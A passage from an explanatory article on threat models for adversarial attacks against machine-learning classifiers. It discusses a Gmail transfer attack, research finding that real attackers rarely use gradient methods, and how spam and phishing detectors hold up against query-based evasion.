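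Gmail fits TAPM poorly. Before the fix, the public model was the target itself, and afterwards the main remaining transfer threat was an attacker who trains substitutes. Since nobody looks at the bytes of a file, the attacker also has no reason to keep the changes small. Sitawarin and colleagues name malware detection as a task where one failed attempt exposes the attacker, but Nasr and colleagues could send test files between their own accounts and see which arrived. It is unknown whether Google would have stopped a stranger from doing the same.

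### What real attackers do

Researchers working with the company carried out the Gmail attack, and criminals may have no use for such methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently, and NIST appears to recount this same study. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and attackers had altered others with tricks known for decades.

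*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, where it considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack. This doesn't rule out gradient attacks, since a successful one may leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

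Their other cases give TAPM mixed support. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. It also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may never learn which message led to detection. An operator with such a system can reasonably leave query-based attacks out of the threat model.

In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, so a limit of 1,000 queries would not have stopped either. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages and used no gradients.

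Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because they are the more common kind of attacker. This supports PubDef's general approach, but training on PGD examples from public models may do nothing against simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. An operator could test the classifier on pictures altered in these ways before training with PubDef.
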